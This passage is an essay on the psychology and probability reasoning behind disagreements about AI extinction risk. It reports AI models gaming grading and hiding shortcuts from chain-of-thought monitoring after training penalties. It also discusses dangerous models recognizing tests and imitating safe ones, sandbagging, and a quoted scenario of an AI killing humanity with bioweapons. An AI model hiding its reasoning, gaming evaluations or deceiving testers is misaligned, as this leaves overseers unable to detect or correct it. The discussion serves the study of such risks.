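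The evidence that people adopt grand beliefs to relieve anxiety is also weaker than it once seemed. Earlier studies suggested that making people feel they lacked control increased their belief in a controlling god or in conspiracies. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* lists several failures to reproduce such results, including seven experiments by van Elk and Lodder that found none of the predicted effects on magical thinking or conspiracy beliefs. It is reasonable to suspect that relief from worry attracts people to a belief, but the evidence is too weak to assume it.

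### *When Prophecy Fails*

The best-known account of a belief surviving refutation is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It follows a group led by Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by posing as believers.

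No saucers came, and early on the 21st Martin announced a new message: the group had spread so much light that humanity had won a reprieve. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity now called the newspapers and sought converts. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with one another or with what they have seen. He argued that winning converts eased the discomfort because a belief seems more credible when more people share it.

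Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that the central claims of *When Prophecy Fails* were false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date. In September 1954, a magazine printed a letter about the prophecy by Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's most important followers. The book says that apparently none of the letter's recipients published it. The researchers' own notes record Laughead telling some visiting teenagers that only 144,000 people would be saved, and adding, "that's pretty select, isn't it?"

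The notes also show how far the observers shaped events. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and he played along. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation, walked out and told Laughead that he was struggling with his faith. Laughead gave a speech about how he had given up nearly everything and could not allow himself to doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken then went back inside and said his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the reprieve.

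The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Kelly also cites studies that found recruitment to other groups, including Pentecostals and Jehovah's Witnesses, did not surge after their prophecies failed and sometimes fell.

Kelly's critics think this goes too far. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure. Kelly replies that only continued belief in the specific prophecy would support the book. Both points can be right. Laughead later suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", and within two years Martin was telling a newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. A vaguer belief with no date had replaced the prediction that anyone could check. That fits the idea that people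 use untestability to defend their beliefs, though one small group with many undercover psychologists in it can't establish a general rule.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* pointed out that, if Kelly is right, the psychologists are a better example of their own theory than Martin was, because they made a prediction, watched it fail, misreported the result and campaigned to spread the theory.

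The theory of cognitive dissonance never depended on this one case, but one of its standard laboratory tests has also come into question. In that test, people write an essay against their own opinion, and the theory predicts that those who feel they chose to write it will change their minds more. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) found no such effect of choice. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that people will become more convinced when their forecasts about AI fail. Some may, but others may quietly drop the subject, as most of Martin's followers seem to have done.

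### The charges of religion and of company interest

A prediction about superintelligence can resemble a religious prophecy and still be true. Critics sometimes describe belief in superintelligence as a religion, and a common joke calls the singularity "the rapture of the nerds". The belief does predict an event that will destroy or redeem the world, hold that only a few people have understood this, and, in its hopeful version, promise an escape from death. But someone who warned in 1960 that a nuclear war could end civilization was also foretelling an apocalypse and asking people to change their ways, and the weapons that could cause it existed. The criticism is stronger when it concerns how people hold the belief, such as whether they will name anything that would change their minds, or how they treat members who leave.

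Another charge is that the belief serves AI companies. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", which set off a public debate about extinction. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), argues that the industry itself imposed the story that AI could kill everyone. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and that the supposed danger of AI flatters these men by implying that their genius created it. Journalists then treat the people who build AI as the natural authorities on whether it will kill everyone.

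Ball is right that building a system doesn't make someone an expert on its long-term effects on society. But Ball also writes that the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" and not the numbers or probabilities. This moves the dispute away from anything a measurement could settle, as some participants did in the experiment on same-sex marriage. It is worth pointing out a misleading framing, but doing so doesn't show how likely the catastrophe is.

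Alexander (2026) replied to this kind of suspicion in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a week after Ball's article came out. Cynics disagree about what the companies gain from talk of extinction. Some think it advertises a powerful product, and others think it distracts from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular theory is that it will lead governments to ban everyone except a few large firms. Alexander calls all of these theories clearly false and gives three reasons.

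Experts outside the AI companies are just as worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Some people have also risked money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

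Another reason is that some of the executives held these views before they had anything to sell. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Alexander's last reason is that such plots would be incredibly dumb.

The comparison with outsiders is the most useful part of this reply. If company interest produced the worry, people without that interest should worry less, and Alexander's evidence suggests they don't. Ball could answer that the industry's story has spread to universities too, so the academics' opinions aren't independent. The survey alone can't rule that out, but Amodei's views in 2013 make it less likely that companies invented the story. Companies may still choose when and how loudly to repeat it, and people can profit from giving a warning even if they sincerely believe it.

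People can also have a financial incentive to play down the risks of AI. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with two researchers now alarmed about AI, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Barnett and colleagues have a similar financial stake.

### Explaining disbelief

Those who fear superintelligence have psychological explanations of their own for why others don't. The usual one is normalcy bias, the tendency to assume before or during a disaster that life will carry on as usual. People who hear a fire alarm often look around to see whether anyone else is leaving. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley reported an experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two other people in the room,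 secretly working for the experimenters, ignored it.

Sceptics with calm colleagues and pessimists with alarmed ones may both be judging the danger partly by how their colleagues react. In ordinary life, the assumption that tomorrow will resemble today is usually correct. Most fire alarms, for example, are drills or faults, so a person who stays seated is usually right but makes a serious mistake when there is a real fire.

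### What a psychological explanation can prove

If you discover that a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, you learn that its reading was never evidence, so you have reason to return to whatever you thought before you looked. You don't learn that the room is at some other temperature. Similarly, rejecting a belief merely because of its origin is a mistake, which philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The origin does matter when the process that produced the belief doesn't depend on whether the belief is true, so the person would have believed it either way.

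The likelihood ratio measures how much a warning should change someone's belief that a danger is real. Suppose a company's staff had a 90% chance of warning of a catastrophe if the danger were real, and an 80% chance if it were not, because warnings are good for business. The ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, so their warning should move someone who thought the danger 10% likely only to about 11%. If independent researchers had a 60% chance of warning if the danger were real and a 20% chance if it were not, the ratio would be 3, and their warning should move the same person from 10% to 25%. It therefore matters whether the academics in Alexander's survey formed their views independently. If they only repeated what the companies told them, their agreement would add almost no evidence.

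All of this affects how much weight to give someone's opinion, but not whether their arguments are sound. A locksmith who tells you your front door is easy to open has an obvious reason to say so, but if he then opens it with a hairpin, his motives no longer matter.

The same test applies to people who aren't worried. If normalcy bias would keep them calm whether or not a catastrophe was coming, their calm is evidence of neither safety nor danger. The strength of an argument that a particular safety method works depends on its premises, even if the person making it is complacent.

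Psychological explanations can also become a way of avoiding tests. A pessimist who attributes all doubt to denial can learn nothing from a well-informed doubter, and the same goes for a sceptic who attributes all worry to religion or money. Popper saw this habit in Vienna around 1919, among Marxists who blamed disbelief in their theory on class interest and psychoanalysts who blamed disbelief in theirs on repression.

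## Confirmation bias and evidence that is read both ways

The Marxists and psychoanalysts whom Popper knew in Vienna saw confirmation of their theories wherever they looked. Psychologists would now call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, read and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. The term covers several habits, including choosing tests that can only confirm one's guess, judging evidence by its conclusion, and looking mainly for evidence one expects to like. Someone can have one of these habits without the others, and some of the experiments behind them have held up better than others.

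### Tests that can only confirm

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers to discover the rule, and he told them whether each set fitted. A typical student guessed "numbers going up in twos", tried 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, heard "yes" both times and confidently announced the rule. But Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of the 29 got it right without announcing a wrong rule first. A student who had tried 1, 2, 3, which doesn't go up in twos, would have heard "yes" and known that the guess was wrong.

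People can easily make the same mistake with AI. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model cheats when someone threatens to shut it down. She adds a threat to fifty difficult coding tasks, and the model cheats on twenty of them. This result fits her guess, but the model might cheat on difficult tasks just as often without a threat. To find out, she has to run the same tasks with the threat removed.

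In 1987 the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha defended the way Wason's students had tested their guesses, which was to check cases where they expected a "yes". This "positive test strategy", as they called it, can often prove a guess wrong. It failed in Wason's task because his rule was much broader than the guess that 2, 4, 6 suggests, so every set that fitted the guess also fitted the rule. If the thing you are looking for is rare, looking where you expect it is usually the quickest way to discover a mistake.

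For example, suppose a model cheats on 50 of 1,000 tasks, and an engineer guesses that it cheats on exactly the 50 tasks that have a time limit. It actually cheats on 30 of those and 20 others. If she checks a task with a time limit, there is a 40% chance (20 in 50) that the model won't cheat, which would disprove her guess. If she checks a task without one, the chance of disproving it is only about 2% (20 in 950). So researchers can design tests to tempt a model into misbehaving without being biased, but it would be biased to treat the results as showing how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, or what caused the misbehaviour, without running the comparison.

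### Judging evidence by its conclusion

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran the best-known experiment on how people judge evidence, published as *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They recruited 48 Stanford students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding the opposite. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, while the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. The experimenters varied which method was paired with which finding, so a student's rating of a study could not simply reflect a preference for one method.

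The students rated how well each study had been done on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the other. Opponents gave the same studies −2.1 and −0.3. When asked how their own views had changed, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. The same mixed evidence seemed to have driven the two groups apart, and the experiment became famous for this polarization.

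Later research has supported the finding of biased ratings much more strongly than the finding of polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that people's ratings of essays on two controversial issues were substantially biased, and they saw polarization on the death penalty when people reported their own change of attitude. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization after mixed evidence occurs but is infrequent. The original experiment's evidence for polarization was weak because it relied on students to judge how much their own views had changed and had no control group.

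Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, corrected both. In three experiments, they randomly assigned people different evidence and compared opinions across the groups. The experiments concerned gun control (2,122 people), the minimum wage (1,169) and the death penalty (686). The last two figures come from *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, a list of corrections that leaves the conclusions unchanged. Of 24 estimated effects on supporters and opponents, 23 were in the direction of the evidence. People who read two studies finding that the death penalty deters crime believed in deterrence more than people who read two studies finding the reverse, by about one point on a seven-point scale for both supporters and opponents.

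One group of 118 people received the same mixture of evidence as the Stanford students and reacted much as they had. Each side rated the study it agreed with about three points higher than the other, and each side said it had become more extreme. So people judge evidence by its conclusion, and they may sincerely believe that mixed evidence has hardened their views. But comparisons between randomly chosen groups, which don't depend on people's reports of how they changed, gave no sign that evidence moves either side's views in the opposite direction from what it shows.

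An average can hide a few people who moved against the evidence, and the gun control experiment, which Guess and Coppock ran soon after a mass shooting, hardly moved anyone in either direction. Guess and Coppock also suspect that evidence might still drive people apart in disputes where the two sides routinely insult each other, as they do in some arguments about AI. Even so, it would be wrong to assume that showing evidence to a committed pessimist or optimist is pointless or makes things worse. Researchers could test this by giving both groups two invented safety studies, one alarming and one reassuring, and swapping the studies' methods for some participants, as Lord and colleagues did.

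Some suspicion of unwelcome results is reasonable. If a study finds that a herb cures cancer, the study is more likely to be flawed than correct, and Lord and colleagues accepted this kind of reasoning. The mistake is to count the same belief twice. Suppose an optimist reads ten papers on AI safety, marks down the five alarming ones because their conclusions seem implausible, and then feels more confident because all the good papers are reassuring. She judged only the reassuring papers to be good because she was already optimistic, so their agreement is no reason to be more confident.

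### Choosing what to read

Participants in those experiments read what the researchers gave them, but outside the laboratory people can choose what to read. In 2017 the psychologists Jeremy Frimer, Linda Skitka and Matt Motyl offered about 200 people a choice between reading opinions on same-sex marriage that they agreed with and opinions that they opposed. Although choosing the opposing side entered them in a draw for $10 instead of $7, 63% chose their own side. A 2009 review by the psychologist William Hart and colleagues, which combined 91 studies with nearly 8,000 participants, also found a moderate preference, of 0.36 standard deviations, for information that people already agreed with.

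The preference may matter less in daily life than this suggests. Guess and Coppock cite research showing that Facebook users who prefer news that agrees with their views still see and read plenty that doesn't, and that only fairly small groups read very selectively. But people who follow the debate about superintelligence closely may well be one of those groups.

Selective reading can mislead even someone who judges each item fairly. If a chatbot holds a billion conversations a week and goes badly wrong in one in a million, a pessimist can collect a thousand alarming transcripts every week, while an optimist can collect any number of charming ones. All the transcripts would be genuine, but neither collection would show how often the chatbot fails or whether its failures are becoming more or less common.

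### When the same evidence should push people apart

People can react to the same evidence in opposite ways without being biased. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that Bayes' rule sometimes requires them to. In one of their examples, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. The spectator who believes Smith is playing white becomes more confident that Smith is the stronger player, while the one who believes Jones is playing white becomes more confident that Jones is. Neither has reasoned badly, because their different auxiliary assumptions about who is playing white imply different likelihood ratios for the same evidence.

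This can happen even if two people agree completely about how the evidence arises. Jern and colleagues give an example that could explain the Stanford result. Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and Bob is 80% sure that it doesn't. Each also thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts disagree with them. Both assume that a study has a 90% chance of reaching the correct answer if most experts are right, but only a 50% chance if most experts are wrong, because of the experts' bias.

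Two studies will then contradict each other 18% of the time if the experts are right, and 50% of the time if they are wrong. So when Alice and Bob read two contradictory studies, both should become more confident that the experts are wrong. Since each believes that the experts probably disagree with them, each also becomes more confident in their own view. Bayes' rule takes Alice from 80% to about 88% and Bob from 20% to about 12%.

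A pessimist who thinks most AI researchers are complacent and an optimist who thinks most are alarmist could respond to a mixed batch of safety studies in the same way. But they can't both be right about what most researchers think, and a good survey could show who is wrong.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment can't rule out this kind of reasoning by the Stanford students. To see whether people ever reason this way, they asked 417 people to diagnose an imaginary patient who had received two contradictory test results. Some participants had background information that, by Bayes' rule, should have made them surer of their first diagnosis. When the experimenters also asked them to choose which test was right, 43% became surer, compared with 22% in a control group. Without that prompt, their most common reaction was to become less sure. People evidently respond to the logic, but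 not very reliably.

A 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous is closer to the dispute about AI. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it was dangerous. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have thought breakdowns were inevitable and judged a system safe if they were contained, while opponents may have thought that a safe system wouldn't break down. When an AI company catches a model misbehaving and stops it, people can disagree in the same way about whether the incident is evidence of danger or of effective safeguards.

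Some evidence suggests that arguments about AI depend on background assumptions like these. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests who disagreed about AI risk rarely disagreed about current facts. On existential risk, they differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology, and both consider human extinction unacceptable. But LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures to each new danger, as they have with earlier technologies, whereas Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

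LeCun and Yampolskiy therefore interpret a contained failure differently. LeCun expects contained failures to keep happening. Yampolskiy worries about a failure that allows no second chance, and a failure that people recovered from is weak evidence about that risk.

People often leave the assumption that matters unstated. Speakers never stated about a third of the causal claims that Koçak and colleagues identified, so the language models had to infer them from the rest of the argument. This makes the analysis less certain, although two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. The study also analysed what people said, not how they came to believe it, so it can't show how much of the disagreement is due to bias.

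### Conservation of expected evidence

Two people with different assumptions can reasonably react to the same result in opposite ways, but one person can't reasonably treat a result and its opposite as support for the same belief. In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee described this error in witch trials. If the accused had led a wicked life, the court took that as proof of her guilt. If she had led a good life, the court took that as proof too, because witches supposedly try to appear virtuous. It also treated both fear and calm in prison as proof of guilt.

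In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky uses Spee's account to explain the rule that such reasoning breaks. Let H be a claim and E a result that a test might produce. Then:

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

P(H) is the prior, P(H | E) is the posterior if the result occurs, and P(H | not E) is the posterior if it doesn't. The prior must equal the average of the two posteriors, weighted by how likely each outcome is. An average can't be lower than both the numbers being averaged, so if a result would raise your belief, its absence must lower it.

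The rule also links how much a success would raise your confidence to how much a failure would lower it. Suppose you are 50% confident in a theory and 90% sure that a test will turn out as the theory predicts. If success would raise your confidence to 55%, failure has to lower it to 5%. Someone who expects to see another example of AI misbehaviour should therefore learn little from seeing one and much more from its absence.

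To apply the rule to a test of an AI model, let H be "this model has dangerous aims", and suppose the prior is 20%. Suppose a dangerous model has a 60% chance of misbehaving in the test. A safe model may also misbehave, out of confusion or because the instructions were ambiguous, and has a 30% chance of doing so. The overall chance of misbehaviour is then:

$$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.36$$

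Dangerous models account for 0.12 of that 0.36, so if the model misbehaves, the probability that it is dangerous rises to a third. If it behaves well, the probability falls to 0.08/0.64, or 12.5%. The weighted average of the two posteriors is 0.36 × 0.333 + 0.64 × 0.125, which equals the original 20%.

But a dangerous model might recognize the test and behave well on purpose. The table shows how this changes the result, with the prior held at 20% and a safe model's chance of misbehaving held at 30%.

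| What a dangerous model does | Its chance of misbehaving | Probability that the model is dangerous, if it misbehaves | Probability that the model is dangerous, if it behaves well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never recognizes the test | 60% | 33% | 12.5% |
| Recognizes it half the time and then imitates a safe model | 45% | 27% | 16% |
| Always recognizes it and imitates a safe model | 30% | 20% | 20% |
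| Always recognizes it and is more careful than a safe model | 10% | 8% | 24% |

If a dangerous model always imitates a safe one, the test gives no evidence either way. A pessimist can make that assumption, but must then ignore misbehaviour in the test as well as good behaviour. Anyone who treats good behaviour as evidence of danger needs something like the last row, where misbehaviour is reassuring, yet hardly anyone is reassured by a transcript of an AI attempting blackmail.

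Optimists have to follow the same rule. If misbehaviour in a contrived scenario isn't evidence because the scenario is unrealistic, good behaviour in that scenario isn't evidence either. An optimist can't dismiss the tests that models fail and cite the ones they pass, unless the tests differ in a way that was visible before the results came in.

Repeating a test doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 20%, and there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model is a perfect imitator, which behaves exactly like a safe model in every test. A long run of good behaviour can rule out other kinds of dangerous model but not this one, so the probability that the model is dangerous can't fall below about 2.4%. If the chance of perfect imitation is 50%, the limit is about 11%. Two people could start from the same prior, agree about every result and still reach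 very different probabilities, because they disagree about how well a dangerous model could hide. More tests of the same kind won't settle that disagreement, though better ways of detecting hidden aims might.

### Foreseeable changes of mind

Bayes' rule can justify only some polarization. Alice may become surer after reading two contradictory studies, but before she reads them she must allow that they might agree with each other and leave her less sure. If she can tell in advance that she will become more confident whatever the studies find, she isn't following Bayes' rule.

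The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, your present opinion has to match your best estimate of your future rational opinion. Predictable polarization is then irrational, whatever background beliefs people hold. Yet people often can predict which way their opinions will move. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst points to the way people sort themselves into like-minded groups. He concludes that the standard assumptions are too strict and that even predictable polarization can be rational.

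Suppose a graduate has job offers from an AI company and from a nonprofit that warns about extinction. She may reasonably expect five years at the company to make her calmer and five years at the nonprofit to make her more worried. On the standard view, she can't expect the evidence alone to have both effects. She should either already hold the opinion she expects to reach or plan to discount part of the change as her colleagues' influence. Dorst would be more forgiving, but writing down her current view and her reasons for it before she starts would still help.

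### Two findings from Google

Researchers at AI companies now publish many findings about how their models behave, and both sides can usually find support in them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training accident at Google. Engineers meant to improve a model's conduct by penalizing shortcuts, but they mistakenly applied the penalty to the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

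A pessimist can say that training taught the model to hide its behaviour, as one would expect from the theory of "alien drives". An optimist can say that Google noticed the problem, measured it and explained how to avoid it, which is how engineering is supposed to work. Both accounts fit the result, so it is more useful to ask what each side would have predicted beforehand.

The pessimist could have predicted that penalizing a model's written reasoning would make it hide more shortcuts, and agreed to become less worried if it didn't. Suppose this result had a probability of 90% under the pessimist's theory and 60% under the optimist's. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, which is modest evidence for the pessimist's theory. But in March 2025 OpenAI researchers had already reported that penalizing a model's written reasoning can teach it to conceal its intentions. By 2026, well-informed people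 on both sides would have expected something similar, which brings the ratio close to 1. The finding is good evidence that written reasoning becomes less trustworthy when developers penalize what it contains, but much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

The optimist's version also needs a prediction, such as "developers will catch most mistakes of this kind before they release a model". One published mistake does little to confirm that, because nobody can publish a mistake they haven't noticed. In a better test, a separate team would plant errors in training without telling the developers, then count how many the developers found. The optimist would have to say in advance how many would be too few.

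Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. These attempts, like earlier cases of cheating, favour neither side much. The absence of sabotage is more interesting. An optimist who would have dismissed sabotage as a quirk of an artificial test can't treat its absence as reassuring, while a pessimist who would have treated sabotage as a serious warning should be at least slightly less worried.

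The pessimist could reply that the model recognized the tests. This concern is reasonable, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. But if the pessimist is right, sabotage should become more common as researchers make the tests harder to recognize. The optimist should expect little or no increase. Suppose the probability of an increase is 60% under the pessimist's theory and 15% under the optimist's. An increase would then multiply the odds in favour of the pessimist's theory by 4, and the absence of one would roughly halve them.

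## Why detailed stories and all-embracing explanations convince

People usually encounter claims about superintelligence in a story about how events will unfold, or in a theory that seems to explain everything about AI, rather than as a bare probability. Either may be true, but psychologists have found that both tend to convince people more than they should.

### The conjunction rule

A conjunction is a combination of events, such as "it rains tomorrow and the train runs late". It can't be more probable than either event alone, because every day on which both happen is also a day on which it rains. In symbols:

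$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* with an imaginary woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about social justice and joined anti-nuclear protests. The researchers asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When other participants were told only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost all of them avoided the fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people had judged how well each statement matched the description, not how probable it was.

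Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the combination, even though the combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone.

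In partial defence of the forecasters, the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a route to a crisis that the first group had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low. But the estimate still depended on whether somebody had described a route. With AI, a vivid story can lead people to overestimate the probability of a catastrophe, and someone who has never heard a plausible story may underestimate it.

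### The objection about wording

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) that most of the supposed errors in experiments like these don't violate probability theory, partly because calling them errors ignores the difference between the probability of a single case and how often something happens. The wording does affect the answers. When people are asked how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, only 22% give a higher number for feminist bank tellers, according to *So You Think You're a Bayesian?*, which takes the figure from Gigerenzer's work. In ordinary conversation, someone who hears "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may also assume that the first means a bank teller who isn't a feminist.

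Tversky and Kahneman had already found that people are less likely to rate a combination as more common than one of its parts when they are asked for counts instead of percentages. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second question. When the questions asked for the number of men out of 100, that share fell to 25%, and to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman think this wording makes it easy to see that one group is part of the other.

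Asking people to estimate counts doesn't help if they still can't see that one category includes the other. Tversky and Kahneman asked some people how many seven-letter words on four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and others how many would have "n" as their second-last letter. The typical answers were 13.4 and 4.7, although every word that ends in "ing" has "n" in that position. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied to Gigerenzer that judgments of frequency can also be badly and systematically wrong.

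The conversational explanation doesn't account for everything either. When 60 students chose which statement about Linda to bet on for an imaginary $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller, even though that bet can win only if the bet on "bank teller" also wins. Doctors ranking a patient's possible symptoms put an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone 91% of the time. Of the 62 doctors who answered a follow-up question, 60 said they hadn't assumed that a symptom on the list was the patient's only one. The forecasters in Istanbul each saw only one version of the question, so comparing versions couldn't have misled them.

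So the finding holds in a narrower form. People often overlook the conjunction rule when a combination fits a description or supplies a cause, but they do much better when the question makes clear that one group of cases is part of the other. The arrival of superintelligence would be a single event, but a reader can still use Gigerenzer's wording and ask in how many of 100 futures that seem possible today AI causes extinction, and in how many it does so in the way a particular story describes.

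### How a story makes an outcome seem likelier

Imagining an event can make it seem more probable. In an experiment conducted before the 1976 US presidential election and reported in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. The first group thought a Carter victory more likely than the second group did, though imagining it gave them no information about the voters.

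Explaining an outcome also makes it seem more likely. In a 1991 review, the psychologist Derek Koehler argued that to explain or imagine something, people have to treat it as true for a while. During that time they notice evidence that fits it and interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. Explaining why the opposite might happen can reduce the effect.

A gripping story also makes people less critical. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock reported experiments in which people read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs about the world agreed with the story, and the fewer passages they marked as seeming false. It generally made no difference whether the experimenters presented the story as fact or fiction. People who already agreed with the story may have found it easier to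 get absorbed. But in one experiment, instructions that made readers less absorbed also weakened those beliefs, which suggests that absorption has some effect of its own.

Finally, a story supplies causes. Tversky and Kahneman described a meek businessman who had a conviction for smuggling and was under police investigation. When one possible finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed the employee *to prevent him from talking to the police*, 50% did. He might have killed for revenge or in self-defence, so specifying the motive can only lower the probability. But it also explains why such a meek man would kill. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely an effect is given its cause, and then don't allow enough for the chance that the cause is absent.

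### An extinction story

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, in which an AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it finds the remaining people "too much of an impediment". It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray, and uses drones to kill the survivors.

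Readers can easily picture this, and the word "impediment" gives the AI a motive, just as the fear of a witness gave Mr P. one. Other details answer objections. The disease spreads quietly, which explains why doctors don't notice it, and the drones account for people in bunkers. Each answer makes the story more convincing but adds another thing that has to happen. Even someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone should give only a tiny probability to its happening in exactly this way.

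A silly-sounding story about drones also doesn't show that AI won't kill everyone. The general claim covers every route to extinction, including those nobody has thought of, so its probability is the total for all of them. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probabilities by telling stories tend to overrate outcomes that need a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, and underrate outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. A pessimist can say that a plan to keep a superintelligence under control has many ways to fail, and an optimist can say the same of an AI's plan to wipe out humanity.

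### Simple causes and the feeling of understanding

Broad explanations appeal to people partly because they use few causes. In experiments published in 2007, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo asked people to diagnose an alien with two symptoms, which could come from one disease that caused both or two diseases that caused one each. People preferred the single disease. They were willing to choose two, but they needed disproportionately strong evidence about how common the diseases were.

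Suppose one patient in 1,000 has the disease that causes both symptoms, and each of the other two diseases independently affects one in 20. Then one patient in 400 has both of the other diseases, so the two-cause explanation is two and a half times as likely as the single-cause one.

A simple explanation can also make people feel that they understand more than they do. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write a step-by-step explanation of how each device worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People judged their knowledge of film plots much more accurately. A reader who can retell a story about superintelligence probably knows the plot, but may mistake that for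 knowing how an AI would build the factories or design the diseases.

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is a poor sign that an explanation is true. That sense can come from overconfidence or from hindsight bias, the tendency to feel, after learning of an event, that one could have predicted it. For centuries, doctors wrongly attributed illness to an imbalance of four bodily fluids and felt that they understood it.

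Psychologists can make this mistake too. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, accused Kahneman and Tversky of explaining people's judgments with mental shortcuts described so vaguely that they "explain everything and nothing". If judging by resemblance could account for any answer people gave about Linda, it would explain none of them. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, agrees that many of the proposed shortcuts have weaknesses, but is much less sympathetic to the attempt to discredit the experimental findings.

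### When breadth and simplicity are good reasons

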